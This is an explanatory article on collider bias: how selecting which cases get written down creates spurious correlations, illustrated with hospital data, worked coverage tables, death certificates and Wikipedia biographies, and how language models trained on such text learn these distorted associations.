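# Collider bias and spurious correlations created by what gets written down

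## How can a written record create a correlation that the world does not have?

Collider bias is a statistical dependence between two features that appears when someone looks only at cases selected by an effect the features share. The features may be unrelated in the general population, since the selection itself creates the dependence. Epidemiologists first encountered the problem among hospital patients, but it also occurs in other settings where some cases are more likely to be observed than others.

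An event enters the written record when someone finds it worth writing about and someone else keeps the result. The record, meaning the text that people wrote, kept and made available for training AI models, is therefore a non-random sample of the world. If two unrelated features of a person each make an article about that person more likely, the features will usually be correlated among people who have articles. A language model trained on those articles can learn the correlation.

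### Berkson's hospital

Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician, gave the classic statement of the problem in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946). An experimenter forms two groups and then observes what happens to them. A statistician working from hospital files starts after everything has happened, including the patients' admission, yet the two produce tables that look the same.

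In Berkson's hypothetical example, a researcher suspects that gallbladder disease plays a part in diabetes, so he compares how common it is among a hospital's diabetics and among its patients with defects of eyesight. Kraus (1954) explains in *The Use of Hospital Data* that this comparison can mislead because each disease has its own chance of bringing a person to hospital, so someone with two diseases is more likely to be admitted than someone with only one of them. Two diseases can therefore be associated among hospital patients even if they are not associated in the population. Kraus thought the risk of this was high here because gallbladder disease itself sends people to hospital.

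The effect had been shown only by arithmetic, and about thirty years passed before anyone measured it in real patients. Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, reported household interviews with 2,784 people from random samples of the general population about their illnesses and any hospital stay in the previous six months. In the whole group, respiratory disease was almost unrelated to disease of the bones and organs of movement, which affected 7.6% of people with respiratory disease and 7.2% of people without respiratory disease. The odds ratio (the odds of having one disease among people with the other, divided by the odds among people without the other, so that 1 means no association) was 1.06. Among the 257 people with a recent hospital stay, it was 4.06. The difference arose because 5 of the 17 people with both diseases (29%) had been in hospital, compared with between 7% and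 10% of everyone else.

Five patients are very few to base so exact a figure on. Sackett's other example has even weaker support. The odds ratio between fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease fell from 1.89 in the population to 0.37 in hospital, but only one hospital patient had both, so the drop could be due to chance. Catalog of Bias, an online reference on errors in health research, describes a more convincing case from 2016, when Krumkamp and colleagues made two comparisons among children in hospital. There is evidence that malaria makes salmonella infection more likely. When the researchers compared children who had salmonella with uninfected children, malaria looked protective, with an odds ratio of 0.4. When they compared the salmonella group with children who had other bacterial infections, malaria looked like a risk factor, with an odds ratio of 1.9. A child in hospital without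 a bacterial infection must be there for some other reason, and malaria is a likely one.

### The collider, and explaining away

These cases share a structure, which a causal diagram makes easy to see. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second:

A → S ← B

Here A and B are the two diseases, and S is hospital admission, which is 1 for people who are admitted and 0 for everyone else. S is a collider because arrows from both A and B point to it. A and B have no arrow between them and no common cause, so in the whole population, knowing whether someone has A doesn't help predict whether they have B. Conditioning on S means looking only at cases where S has a particular value. For example, anyone who studies the patients on a ward is looking only at cases where S = 1.

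*Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) uses two coins and a bell to illustrate what conditioning does. The bell rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The coins do not affect each other, but someone who hears the bell and sees tails on one coin knows that the other shows heads. If the visible coin shows heads instead, the other is still equally likely to show heads or tails.

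In what is called explaining away, once an effect has occurred, learning that one possible cause is present makes another less likely, and learning that it is absent makes the other more likely. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) gives a medical example in which a genetic variant and smoking both cause heart disease but are unrelated in the population. Among heart patients, those without the variant are more likely to be smokers than those with it, because something else must have caused their illness.

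Hernán and colleagues add that the dependence appears even if one conditions only on a consequence of the collider. For example, people who take a drug prescribed for heart disease will show the same link between variant and smoking as the heart patients. Similarly, if wealth and scandal both make people famous, any collection that favors the famous will link wealth with scandal, even though its compilers never looked at either. They also note that chance associations shrink as a sample grows, while associations due to structure do not. A larger record with the same rules of entry therefore gives a more precise estimate that is just as biased.

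### Ten thousand people, some of them rich

Take a population of 10,000 in which 10% are rich and 10% are in a scandal, independently of each other. Writers mostly ignore people with neither feature, and cover 1% of them. They cover half of the people who have exactly one of the features and three quarters of the people who have both. (The 75% is roughly what results if wealth and scandal each have a separate even chance of attracting a writer.)

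| | People in the world | Chance of entering the record | People in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rich nor in a scandal | 8,100 | 1% | 81 |
| Rich only | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| In a scandal only | 900 | 50% | 450 |
| Both | 100 | 75% | 75 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,056 |

In the world, 10% of rich people are in a scandal, and so are 10% of everyone else. The record has 525 rich people, and 75 of them (14%) are in a scandal. It also has 531 people who are not rich, and 450 of them (85%) are in a scandal. Someone who knew the population only from its newspapers would conclude that being rich makes people much less likely to be in a scandal.

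The correlation is negative even though people with both features are the most likely to get into the record, mostly because nobody wrote about 8,019 of the ordinary people. If writers had covered half of the ordinary people too, the record would contain 4,050 of them, and the rate of scandal among its non-rich would be 450 in 4,500, or exactly 10%. As things are, writers rarely cover a person who is not rich unless there is a scandal. The size and direction of the distortion depend on all four coverage rates together, and other rates would give a weaker correlation, a positive one or none.

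### What a text predictor learns

A text predictor, such as a pretrained language model, takes the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training adjusts the model to give higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes this as estimating the conditional patterns of the training corpus, which was also the aim of older models that counted which words follow which. The paper's working hypothesis is that the model's probabilities match the corpus at least approximately.

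We should expect the model to match the record because training minimizes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose that a passage from the record above has introduced someone who is not rich, and that the next word settles whether there was a scandal. The average penalty is 0.43 for a model that puts 85% on scandal and 1.97 for a model that puts 10% on it, the true rate in the world. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards 85%, which is the right answer for predicting this text.

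McMilin (2022), in *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models*, puts the same point in notation. The model is meant to learn P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y given the features X, but it learns P(Y | X, S = 1), the probability of Y given X among cases that entered the dataset. Cases with S = 0 are absent from the dataset, so a better training method cannot give them more weight.

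Current training practice does not remove this selection. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model whose main pretraining run covered 30 trillion tokens of web pages, public code, books, academic papers, news and other material. The company used no text generated by language models at this stage and tried to remove any that its sources contained. But human writers and editors had still chosen what to put in those sources, and the company's own processing selected from them again. The developers compared candidate designs partly by how well they predicted held-out text, which is text kept back from training. People also chose to write and keep that text, so a model can predict it very well and still be wrong about the rate of scandal.

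Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, compare everything that lies between the world and the training corpus to a camera. This includes what people put on the internet, how someone scraped and filtered it, and how software split it into tokens. Anything that cannot pass through the camera is out of the model's reach. They also argue that a good predictor has to model both the world and the camera, since the camera's output depends on both. If so, a capable model may well represent the fact that most people never appear in a newspaper. Some text, such as a census, also reports population rates directly. Even so, training rewards the model for correctly predicting the text that comes next.

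### Four distortions

The scandal example contains more than one error, and it helps to take them apart.

The simplest distortion in a record is a wrong frequency. Half of the people in the record are rich, compared with a tenth of the people in the world. Munafò and colleagues note a similar gap in the UK Biobank, a health study that invited about 9 million people and recruited some 500,000. Of its participants, 11% smoked, compared with 19% of the general population. Wrong frequencies don't always produce wrong associations. Kraus imagined a population where 60% of people smoke and smoking has no link with lung cancer. Hospitals admit half of the lung cancer patients and 0.5% of everyone else, whether or not they smoke. Lung cancer patients then make up 9% of the hospital sample and only 0.1% of the population, but 60% of them smoke in both places, and so do 60% of the other patients. Smoking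 and lung cancer remain unrelated in the sample because smoking doesn't affect who is admitted.

A record has a cut-off range when it includes only cases above or below some value of a feature. If a newspaper prints obituaries only of people with large fortunes, its readers see little variation in wealth, and wealth will seem to matter less for length of life than it does. A cut on one feature cannot create a link between independent features, but it can hide much of a link that exists. Often, however, the cut is made on a result that several features produce together. *The Collider Bias Theory of (Not Quite) Everything* simulates 180 pupils whose intelligence and diligence have a positive correlation of about 0.35, and sorts them into six classes by academic results. Within the classes, the brighter pupils tend to be the lazier ones. The effect is weaker in the top and bottom classes because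 they have a limit on only one side. The top class, for example, has no upper limit to exclude a pupil who is both brilliant and hard-working.

The false link between wealth and scandal is collider bias proper, a new dependence between features. It is easier to miss than a wrong frequency, because researchers often assume that an unrepresentative sample still gets associations about right. Munafò and colleagues tested this assumption in a British birth cohort and a smaller sub-study within it. Smokers were less likely to be in the sub-study, and mothers with degrees were more likely. A genetic score for smoking had no association with the mother's education in the full cohort (odds ratio 1.01, from 7,046 people), but the odds ratio in the sub-study was 1.20 (from 791 people). The two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is only suggestive, but it is in the direction that explaining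 away predicts. A mother in the sub-study with a high genetic risk of smoking was more likely to have some other trait that made inclusion more likely, such as a degree.

Selective mention happens within a document, after its subject has entered the record, because nobody writes down everything about a person. Suppose that articles about rich people in scandals always mention their wealth, while only half of the articles about other rich people do. Then 300 articles mention wealth, and 75 of them, or 25%, report a scandal, although only 14% of the recorded rich were in one. If an article doesn't mention wealth, a predictor also can't assume that the person was not rich.

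### Confounding, and inequalities that are really there

Some misleading correlations in text come from confounding rather than selection. Confounding is a dependence between two variables that comes from a shared cause. In an example from Hernán and colleagues, people who carry matches get lung cancer more often than people who do not, because smokers carry matches. The arrows run from smoking to both variables, whereas in collider bias they run from both variables to S. A complete survey of the population would still show the link between matches and cancer, and a predictor that had learned it would make correct forecasts for new people. The link would mislead only someone who stopped carrying matches to avoid cancer, since observing a variable is different from intervening on it. The link between wealth and scandal is unreliable even for prediction across the population, because a complete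 survey would not show it.

The remedies also differ, as McMilin (2022) explains in *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models*. Correcting for confounding requires conditioning on the common cause, while correcting for collider bias requires not conditioning on the common effect. An analyst with data on everyone can avoid conditioning on the common effect, but a developer who trains a model on the record cannot, because the selection took place before the developer received the data.

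Other correlations in text are unwelcome but accurate. Language models associate gender with occupation and college major, and McMilin points out that many of these associations reflect real inequalities. If most engineers in a country are men, a random sample of its engineers would show that too, so the association would not be an artifact of the record. To find associations that selection alone could explain, McMilin looked for features that have no link with gender in the world, such as the date. The effects of selection and real inequality are harder to separate for occupation, because writers may cover male engineers more readily than female ones, and the record would then exaggerate a real difference.

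## When does selection create a correlation, and which way does it point?

The false link between wealth and scandal came from four coverage rates: those for people with both features, neither, only wealth, and only scandal. For any two yes-or-no features, the four corresponding rates determine how much the record changes the odds ratio, regardless of how common the features are in the world.

### The selection odds ratio

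Let p11 be the share of the population with both features, p10 the share with only the first, p01 the share with only the second, and p00 the share with neither. The odds ratio in the world is

(p11 × p00) / (p10 × p01)

Now let s11, s10, s01 and s00 be the chances that a person in each group enters the record. The number of people the record holds from each group is proportional to the group's share times its chance of entry, so p11 becomes p11 × s11, and so on. Substituting these products and collecting the s terms gives

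odds ratio in the record = odds ratio in the world × (s11 × s00) / (s10 × s01)

The last fraction is the selection odds ratio. *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables* (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016) proves the result for unrelated features and notes that it also holds for features that are already associated. If the features are unrelated in the world, the odds ratio in the record equals the selection odds ratio.

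The table below shows three rules for who gets recorded, each applied to the same 10,000 people as before. Of these people, 10% are rich and, independently, 10% are in a scandal.

| Rule of entry | Neither | Rich only | Scandal only | Both | Selection odds ratio | Scandal rate among the recorded rich | Scandal rate among the recorded non-rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either feature suffices | 1% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 0.03 | 14% | 85% |
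| Separate chances multiply | 1% | 5% | 4% | 20% | 1 | 31% | 31% |
| Both features needed | 1% | 2% | 2% | 50% | 12.5 | 74% | 18% |

The first row is the earlier example, where the association is negative because writers cover so few people with neither feature. If writers never covered such people, s00 would be zero and so would the odds ratio. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) gives an example based on a simplified version of British testing policy in early 2020. Suppose only frontline health workers and people ill enough for hospital could get a test. The only people with mild symptoms in the data would then be health workers. Working in health care would appear to go with milder disease even if it exposed people to more of the virus.

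Selection creates a positive association when a case usually needs both features to be recorded. A newspaper might rarely report on rich people without scandals or on ordinary people's scandals, but report a rich person's scandal half the time. Its readers would conclude that the rich are four times as likely as others to be in a scandal. If the newspaper required both features without exception, everyone in it would be rich and in a scandal, so readers would have nobody to compare them with.

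In the middle row, wealth multiplies the chance of coverage by 5, scandal multiplies it by 4, and the two together multiply it by 20. Scandals are greatly overrepresented in the record, but equally so for the rich and everyone else, so no association appears. Griffith and colleagues give the general rule that the false association is positive if the joint effect on selection is more than the product of the separate effects, negative if it is less, and absent if it is equal.

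The rule is about multiplying chances, but logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, multiplies odds, so it is easy to apply the rule on the wrong scale. Suppose that each feature multiplies the odds of coverage by 4, with no interaction between them in the logistic model. If writers cover half of the people with neither feature, they cover 80% of people with one feature and 94% of people with both, and the selection odds ratio is 0.74. If they cover only one in a thousand people with neither, the ratio is 0.99. Odds and chances are nearly the same when coverage is rare, but they differ more when coverage is common because a chance cannot rise above 100%.

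Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale*, model the logarithm of the chance of selection as a sum of one term for each feature and an interaction term for the pair. Under this model, selection shifts the logarithm of the odds ratio between the features by exactly the interaction term. They also simulated other selection rules, including a logistic one, with a yes-or-no exposure. The interaction term from the log-additive model still tracked the size of the bias, even though the model no longer matched the selection rule.

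Selection can leave the odds ratio unchanged and still distort other measures of association. Suppose that 20% of the rich and 10% of everyone else are in scandals, and that a scandal multiplies anyone's chance of coverage by 4. Among people who get coverage, 50% of the rich and 31% of the others will be in scandals. The odds ratio is 2.25 both in the whole population and among those covered, but the ratio of the two rates falls from 2 to 1.6.

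### Berkson's effect can be positive

*A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (2020) cites Berkson's 1946 paper as showing that diseases that are independent in the general population can be positively correlated among hospital patients. However, people often describe Berkson's paradox as a source of spurious negative correlations. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a review of methods, mentions only "spurious negative associations" when it explains the bias.

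Two examples that Nguyen and colleagues adapted from Berkson's tables show that selection can create either a positive or a negative correlation. Both use a population of 10 million in which 3% of people have an inflamed gallbladder, whether or not they have diabetes. In the first example, the hospital sample includes 0.41% of people with neither disease, 0.56% of those with diabetes only, 0.45% of those with gallbladder disease only and 0.93% of those with both. The odds ratio in the sample is 1.5, a positive correlation. In the second, the rates in the same order are 0.5%, 5.5%, 3.0% and 10.2%, and the odds ratio is about 0.31, a negative correlation.

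The belief that the effect is always negative probably comes from a natural assumption about how people enter a sample. Suppose that each feature gives a person its own separate chance of entry, q for the first and r for the second, and that anyone can also enter for unrelated reasons with chance t. A person stays out only if every route fails. Working through the algebra,

s11 × s00 − s10 × s01 = −(1 − t) × q × r

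The right-hand side is negative whenever both features affect entry and entry isn't certain for everyone, so the selection odds ratio is below 1. Among people who stay out, the features show no association, because the overall chance of staying out is the product of the separate chances for each feature. *Berkson's bias revisited* (Peritz, 1984) describes the same pattern under Berkson's independence assumption, with the odds ratio tending to fall among the selected and staying unchanged among the rest.

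Selection creates a positive association between two conditions when people with both are selected more often than the separate effects of each would predict. In Sackett's household survey, respiratory disease alone and bone disease alone barely raised the chance of a hospital stay, but having both raised it about threefold. The selection odds ratio was 3.8. For fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease it was 0.19, which pushes the association in the negative direction. Both figures depend on very few patients.

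Knowing that both features make entry more likely is therefore not enough to determine the sign of the association. Nguyen and colleagues prove the weaker result that the association must in that case be negative either among people who get in or among those who don't. Under the both-features-needed rule above, for example, wealth and scandal have an odds ratio of 12.5 among people in the record and 0.52 among those left out.

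If one feature raises the chance of entry and the other lowers it, the association must be positive in at least one of the two groups. Holding a shared effect fixed in an analysis has a similar result. *Gene-environment dependencies lead to collider bias in models with polygenic scores* describes work by Day and colleagues on sex and genetic variants that affect height. The variants are not on the sex chromosomes, so men and women should carry them equally often, but adjusting for height produced a strong association between the variants and sex. Women are shorter on average, so a woman as tall as a given man is likely to carry more of the variants that make people tall.

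The sign can differ even between two collections of the same kind. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* reports that genetic variants associated with more education were positively correlated with variants associated with being female among customers of 23andMe, a genetic testing company, but negatively correlated in UK Biobank. The signs probably differ because the two projects recruited different kinds of people.

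### Traits that vary by degree

Most features that attract writers vary by degree, as talent and beauty do in an example from the sociologists Elwert and Winship, which *Covariates* summarizes. In the example, talent and beauty are unrelated, but each helps an actor succeed in Hollywood. Explaining away therefore makes them negatively correlated among successful actors.

To see how strong the effect can be, suppose talent and beauty are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An actor enters the record if talent plus beauty exceeds some threshold. Before selection, the sum and difference of the two traits each have variance 2 and are independent of each other, so selecting on the sum doesn't change the distribution of the difference. If selection removes a share d of the sum's variance, that variance falls to 2(1 − d).

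Each trait equals half the sum plus or minus half the difference. This gives the covariance and variance of the traits among recorded actors:

covariance = [2(1 − d) − 2] / 4 = −d/2

variance of each trait = [2(1 − d) + 2] / 4 = 1 − d/2

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation, −d/(2 − d). When the traits have a true correlation r, the sum starts with variance 2(1 + r) and the difference with 2(1 − r), and the same steps give

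correlation in the record = [(1 + r)(1 − d) − (1 − r)] / [(1 + r)(1 − d) + (1 − r)]

| Share of people who enter the record | Share of the sum's variance removed (d) | Correlation in the record if the true value is 0 | Correlation in the record if the true value is +0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Top half | 0.64 | −0.47 | −0.19 |
| Top tenth | 0.83 | −0.71 | −0.52 |
| Top hundredth | 0.90 | −0.82 | −0.70 |

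As the threshold rises, most people who pass it do so only narrowly. Their talent and beauty add up to nearly the same total, so more of one means less of the other. Removing only the quarter of people with the lowest totals is enough to hide a true correlation of +0.3, reducing it to about zero.

Epidemiologists have found such reversals in real data. Smoking during pregnancy makes both low birth weight and infant death more likely, but among babies of low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked die less often. Some researchers therefore doubted that smoking was harmful. Hernández-Díaz and colleagues later gave an explanation, which is recounted in *Collider and reporting biases involved in the analyses of cause of death* (Laanani, Viallon and colleagues, 2023). Birth defects and malnutrition also cause low birth weight, so a small baby whose mother did not smoke is more likely to have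 one of these problems than a small baby whose mother did, and they can be more dangerous than the effects of smoking.

Even with a high bar, talent and beauty can remain independent among recorded actors. This happens if each extra point of either trait multiplies an actor's chance of entry by the same factor. Recorded actors will then have more of both traits than other people, but the traits will not be correlated. Gkatzionis and colleagues show that, for a normally distributed outcome, selection changes the slope relating it to another feature by the interaction term times the variance left in the outcome once that feature is known. Here the interaction term is zero, so selection leaves the slope unchanged. The multiplicative rule can only hold over a limited range, again because a chance cannot exceed 100%. The figures in the table are for a sharp threshold, and a gradual one would remove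 less of the sum's variance and produce a weaker correlation.

### Selection on one feature, or on something further along

If only one of two features affects entry into the record, the selection odds ratio is 1. For instance, if writers respond to scandal and ignore wealth, s11 equals s01 and s10 equals s00, so the terms in the ratio cancel. When traits vary by degree, selecting people above a cutoff on one trait weakens its correlation with the other, but doesn't change the slope from regressing the other trait on the selected one. A true correlation of 0.30 falls to 0.13 if only the top tenth on one trait enter the record.

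Selection can also have little effect on a correlation when the features only modestly affect entry. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* compared all participants in a dataset with those who agreed to let researchers link their health insurance records. The odds ratio between smoking and having had a proctoscopic examination was 0.69 in the full data and 0.76 among those who agreed, which implies a selection odds ratio of only 1.1.

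Selection can also create a correlation between two features when neither influences it directly. Hernán and colleagues show that it is enough for selection to depend on a cause of each. In one of their examples, a study of smoking and heart disease relies on volunteers. People with a healthy lifestyle are more likely to volunteer and less likely to smoke, while people with a family history of heart disease are more likely both to volunteer and to fall ill. If either reason is enough for someone to volunteer, smokers in the study will have a family history of heart disease more often than non-smokers, and smoking will look more dangerous than it is.

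Selection can also act on a consequence of the collider, and a random sample of a selected collection is as distorted as the whole collection. Suppose newspapers cover people at the rates in the either-feature-suffices row, and an archive then keeps only a random 80% of the people covered. All four chances of selection are multiplied by 0.8, which cancels in the selection odds ratio, so the ratio remains 0.03.

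If the archive also keeps 20% of the people whom no newspaper covered, the selection odds ratio rises to 0.54, because ordinary people now make up a much larger part of the archive. But including more cases can also move an association away from the truth. Under the middle row's rule, where chances multiply, newspapers create no association, so the selection odds ratio is 1. Keeping the same 20% would raise it to 1.28, because the chances no longer multiply once the same amount is added to each.

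### Several filters in sequence

Text usually passes through several filters before a model trains on it. Someone has to notice an event and someone has to write it up. A publisher or archive has to keep the text, a crawler (a program that downloads web pages) has to find it, and a developer's quality filter has to let it through. A case's chance of reaching the training data is the product of its chances at each stage, given that it passed the earlier stages. The selection odds ratio for the whole chain is therefore the product of the selection odds ratios of the stages. With invented rates, a chain might look like this:

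| Stage | Neither | Rich only | Scandal only | Both | Selection odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 10% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 0.3 |
| Someone writes it up | 20% | 40% | 40% | 80% | 1 |
| An archive keeps it | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 2 |
| A crawler finds it | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| It passes a quality filter | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| Whole chain | 0.3% | 3% | 1.5% | 9% | 0.6 |

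The archive partly offsets the first stage's distortion because it is especially likely to include scandals among the rich. The quality filter lets through 25% of the text about scandals and 50% of other text, but this does not change the odds ratio. A developer who examined only the crawler and the quality filter would find no distortion in the association, even though the finished dataset distorts it.

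Each added filter can change the size or direction of a correlation. Griffith and colleagues describe a British app where people reported their symptoms and medicines during the COVID-19 pandemic. In an early version of the data, people taking ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, had more than four times the odds of reporting COVID-19. In a later, larger version, they were about twice as likely to report it. Among users who had taken a test, the drugs appeared mildly protective. The researchers who ran the study found that non-random participation was sufficient to explain the association, though this does not prove it was the cause.

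UK Biobank's early test data also covered only people who had volunteered for the study and been tested. Griffith and colleagues found that only 1,410 of its 486,967 participants had test results, and that 811 of the 2,556 characteristics they examined were associated with having been tested. They also modeled selection in a case where smoking had no effect on infection. In 40% of the combinations of selection effects they tried, smoking appeared to at least double or halve the odds of infection. That percentage depends on the range they chose to search, so it isn't the probability that a given study is wrong.

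Researchers have estimated the size of two distortions in death certificates. Laanani and colleagues examined 7.2 million French deaths between 2000 and 2013 to see whether cancer was associated with suicide. A large Swedish study of living people had found that breast cancer raised the risk of suicide by a factor of 1.6. In the French certificates, the odds ratio was 0.04, as if breast cancer almost prevented suicide.

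People enter this record when they die. It includes every suicide, so s11 and s01 are both 1, and the selection odds ratio reduces to s00/s10. This is the chance that someone without cancer dies of something other than suicide in a given period, divided by the same chance for someone with cancer. The ratio is smaller for deadlier cancers. Laanani and colleagues measured the effect by simulating the lives and deaths of 10 million people from national statistics, using the Swedish suicide risks. Selection by death reduced the association for breast cancer by a factor of 1.9, giving an odds ratio of 0.85 among the simulated deaths. The factor was 1.7 for prostate cancer and 9.3 for cancers of the central nervous system.

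The rest of the gap, from 0.85 down to 0.04, is a further factor of 24. Laanani and colleagues attribute most of it to what doctors write on the certificates. Doctors are meant to list conditions that contributed to the death, but they may not know that a person who died by suicide had cancer, or may see no connection. This estimate is less secure than the one for selection by death because it includes everything the simulation left out, including any difference between Sweden and France. But the gap is so large that undoing the selection by death would raise the odds ratio for breast cancer only from 0.04 to about 0.08.

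## What does notability do to associations in encyclopedias and biographies?

Wikipedia's biographies are convenient for studying selection because editors have written down their rule for inclusion and argue about individual cases in public. On 20 June 2026, English Wikipedia had 2,135,812 biographies, 20.38% of them about women, according to WikiProject Women in Red, a volunteer project that writes missing articles about women.

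### Getting and keeping an entry

Editors call a subject notable if it deserves its own article. Wikipedia's guideline *Notability (people)* presumes that a person is notable if several reliable published sources, independent of the person and of each other, have covered them in some depth. These sources should be secondary. Wikipedia's general notability guideline accepts sources in any language, online or offline.

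Under Wikipedia's basic notability test, achievement counts only if someone has written about it. Journalists and publishers first choose what to cover, and Wikipedia's editors then select from what they published. *Gender, race and notability in deletion discussions* (XOR'easter and Bayer, 2023) explains that academics can also qualify by meeting any one of eight criteria, which include having a large impact on a discipline.

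The physicist Donna Strickland had no Wikipedia entry when she won a Nobel Prize in 2018, although her two co-winners had been in the encyclopedia since 2005. *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024) reports that editors had drafted a biography of her but never published it because they did not consider her notable enough.

An article can also be deleted after publication. Administrators quickly remove vandalism and other clear cases. In doubtful cases, any editor can nominate the article for deletion, and volunteers argue about it for roughly a week before an administrator closes the discussion. If they reach no consensus, the article stays. Huq and Ciampaglia collected the outcomes for 80,480 biographies nominated between 2001 and 2023. About 51% were deleted and 43% were kept. Editors merged the other 6% into other articles or replaced them with links to other articles.

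### Features that the threshold ties together

Sex and birth year are almost unrelated in the population, since roughly equal numbers of girls and boys are born in every period, but they are clearly related in Wikipedia. In *Women Through the Glass Ceiling*, Wagner, Graells-Garrido and colleagues (2016) found that women made up 7.8% of people with English entries born before 1900 and 16.8% of those born later. The odds that an entry was about a woman were therefore 2.4 times as high in the later group. The selection odds ratio is also 2.4, because the odds ratio in the population is close to 1. Huq and Ciampaglia's newer data, split at 1907, give a similar figure of 2.2.

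Among people with encyclopedia entries, birth year predicts sex because women's disadvantage changed over time. Universities, parliaments and newspapers excluded women more completely in 1800 than in 1950. If being a woman had instead halved a person's chance of an entry in every century, women would be equally scarce in all periods and birth year would not predict sex. An encyclopedia that treated every source fairly would still reproduce much of the correlation, because its sources would reflect that exclusion.

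The correlation is false as a description of everyone who ever lived, but it is roughly right for members of parliament, because the share of women among them did rise.

The threshold can tie country to eminence in a similar way. In an invented example, a tenth of scientists are eminent in each of two countries, but the first has many newspapers and publishers and the second has few. Editors find enough sources for 80% of the first country's eminent scientists and 20% of its others. For the second country, the figures are 30% and 1%. Among scientists with entries, 31% of those from the first country are eminent, compared with 77% of those from the second. A reader would conclude that the second country produces better scientists, when almost all of its other scientists just have no entry. The guideline accepts foreign sources, but such a gap can still arise because an editor has to find and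 read them. One editor who commented on XOR'easter and Bayer's review thought that an article doesn't get written if there is no information in English.

Talent and scandal are a case of explaining away, since either can attract enough coverage for an entry. Wikipedia's rules weaken the effect a little. Under the guideline for people, for example, the victim of a notable murder may belong in an article about the murder rather than a separate biography. This keeps some people out of the biographies, but the text about them is still in the encyclopedia, and therefore in the training data of a model trained on all of it.

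Biographies also associate sex with family. Wagner and colleagues identified the words most closely associated with each sex in the opening sections of biographies. For women born before 1900, the top three were "her husband", "women's" and "actress". For men they were "served", "elected" and "politician". Selection could produce some of this, because marrying a famous man was one of the few ways a woman who could not hold office could get an entry. Writers may also mention a woman's marriage more readily than a man's. The word counts cannot distinguish between these explanations because they cover only people who already have entries.

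### Are women with entries more notable than men with entries?

Wagner and colleagues reasoned that if women face a higher bar, the women who clear it should be more notable on average than the men. They measured notability mainly by the number of Wikipedia's language editions with an article about the person. They had birth dates for 590,741 people in the English edition. Among people born since 1900, women were especially scarce in the least notable group, those who appeared in only one language edition. That group had 5.62 men for every woman, whereas the ratio would have been 4.94 if sex had no connection with the number of editions.

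In a regression that controlled for profession and decade of birth, women appeared in 13% more language editions than men. Women born since 1900 appeared in more editions than comparable men, but women born earlier appeared in fewer. Wagner and colleagues therefore did not claim that women born before 1900 had to be more notable than men to be included.

They also took a random sample of about 5,000 people born in the 20th century and checked how widely people had searched for their names on Google. Searches passed Google's reporting threshold in an average of 1.93 regions for women and 1.51 for men. This is weak support because the median was zero for both sexes and the comparison did not adjust for profession or year of birth, even though women with entries tend to be younger.

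Women with entries can average more sources than men even if editors apply the same bar to both, so a higher average does not prove that the bar is higher for women. Suppose editors admit anyone with at least five good sources. Of the men who qualify, 60% have five sources and 40% have fifty, while 40% of the women have five and 60% have fifty. The women then average 32 sources and the men 23. This could happen if local newspapers wrote about minor male figures and ignored minor female ones. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the barrier lies with Wikipedia's editors or with the media they rely on.

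Each group's overall chance of entry affects a model trained on the encyclopedia, regardless of who set the barrier. Estimating that chance requires a list of people who could have had an entry, including those who don't. In earlier work, Wagner and colleagues found that the men and women on three reference lists of notable people were equally likely to be in Wikipedia. But the compilers of those lists had also chosen whom to include, and if they demanded more of women, equal coverage would hide a bias.

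University staff lists are a better starting point because they include professors who are unknown outside their university. PsyPost's *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page* describes earlier analyses of sociology, economics and physics, in which male academics were about twice as likely as female ones to have a biography, and women often needed many more publications to get one. ThePrint's *Wikipedia's gender gap is reversing* reports that the newest study, of faculty at 146 leading US research universities, found that women biology professors are now more likely than men to have an entry. If women in biology now need less prominence than men to get an entry, the women with entries could on average be less prominent than the men with entries, the opposite of what Wagner and colleagues found for Wikipedia as a whole.

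The overall share of women has changed more slowly. It was 15.5% in the 2014 data that Wagner and colleagues used, and it passed 20% in December 2024. On 14 March 2026, Wikipedia's WikiProject Women in Red counted 430,722 women among 2,119,863 biographies. Comparing this with the June figures suggests that about 29% of the biographies added in between were about women. A model trained on a recent copy of Wikipedia is therefore exposed to a somewhat different association between sex and fame than one trained on a 2014 copy.

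Koren (2025) argues for the conclusion in the title, *Women are somewhat under-represented on the English-language Wikipedia*. But nobody has a complete count of the men and women in history who would meet the notability rule, so the overall share of biographies that are about women cannot settle how fair the editors are.

### How much does deletion matter?

Huq and Ciampaglia followed 1,975,779 Wikipedia biographies from their creation. At any given article age, a woman's biography was 26% more likely to be nominated for deletion than a man's, adjusting for creation date and whether the subject was alive. In Wikipedia's first years, until around 2006, women's biographies were less likely to be nominated than men's.

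Editors kept 48% of the women's biographies nominated for deletion and 42% of the men's. Editors may nominate women's biographies on weaker grounds, which would make the nominated women more notable than the nominated men. That would be collider bias, since sex and notability would both affect nomination. Or volunteers may work harder to rescue articles about women.

The two differences partly cancel. Editors deleted 2.4% of all the women's biographies in the data and 2.0% of the men's. The data omit deletions made by the faster procedures and may miss many nominated biographies. But even if the true number of deletions were three times as high, editors would have deleted only 7% of the women's biographies and 6% of the men's. Deleting so few biographies cannot change the overall correlations much, though it could matter in a small group where deletion is common.

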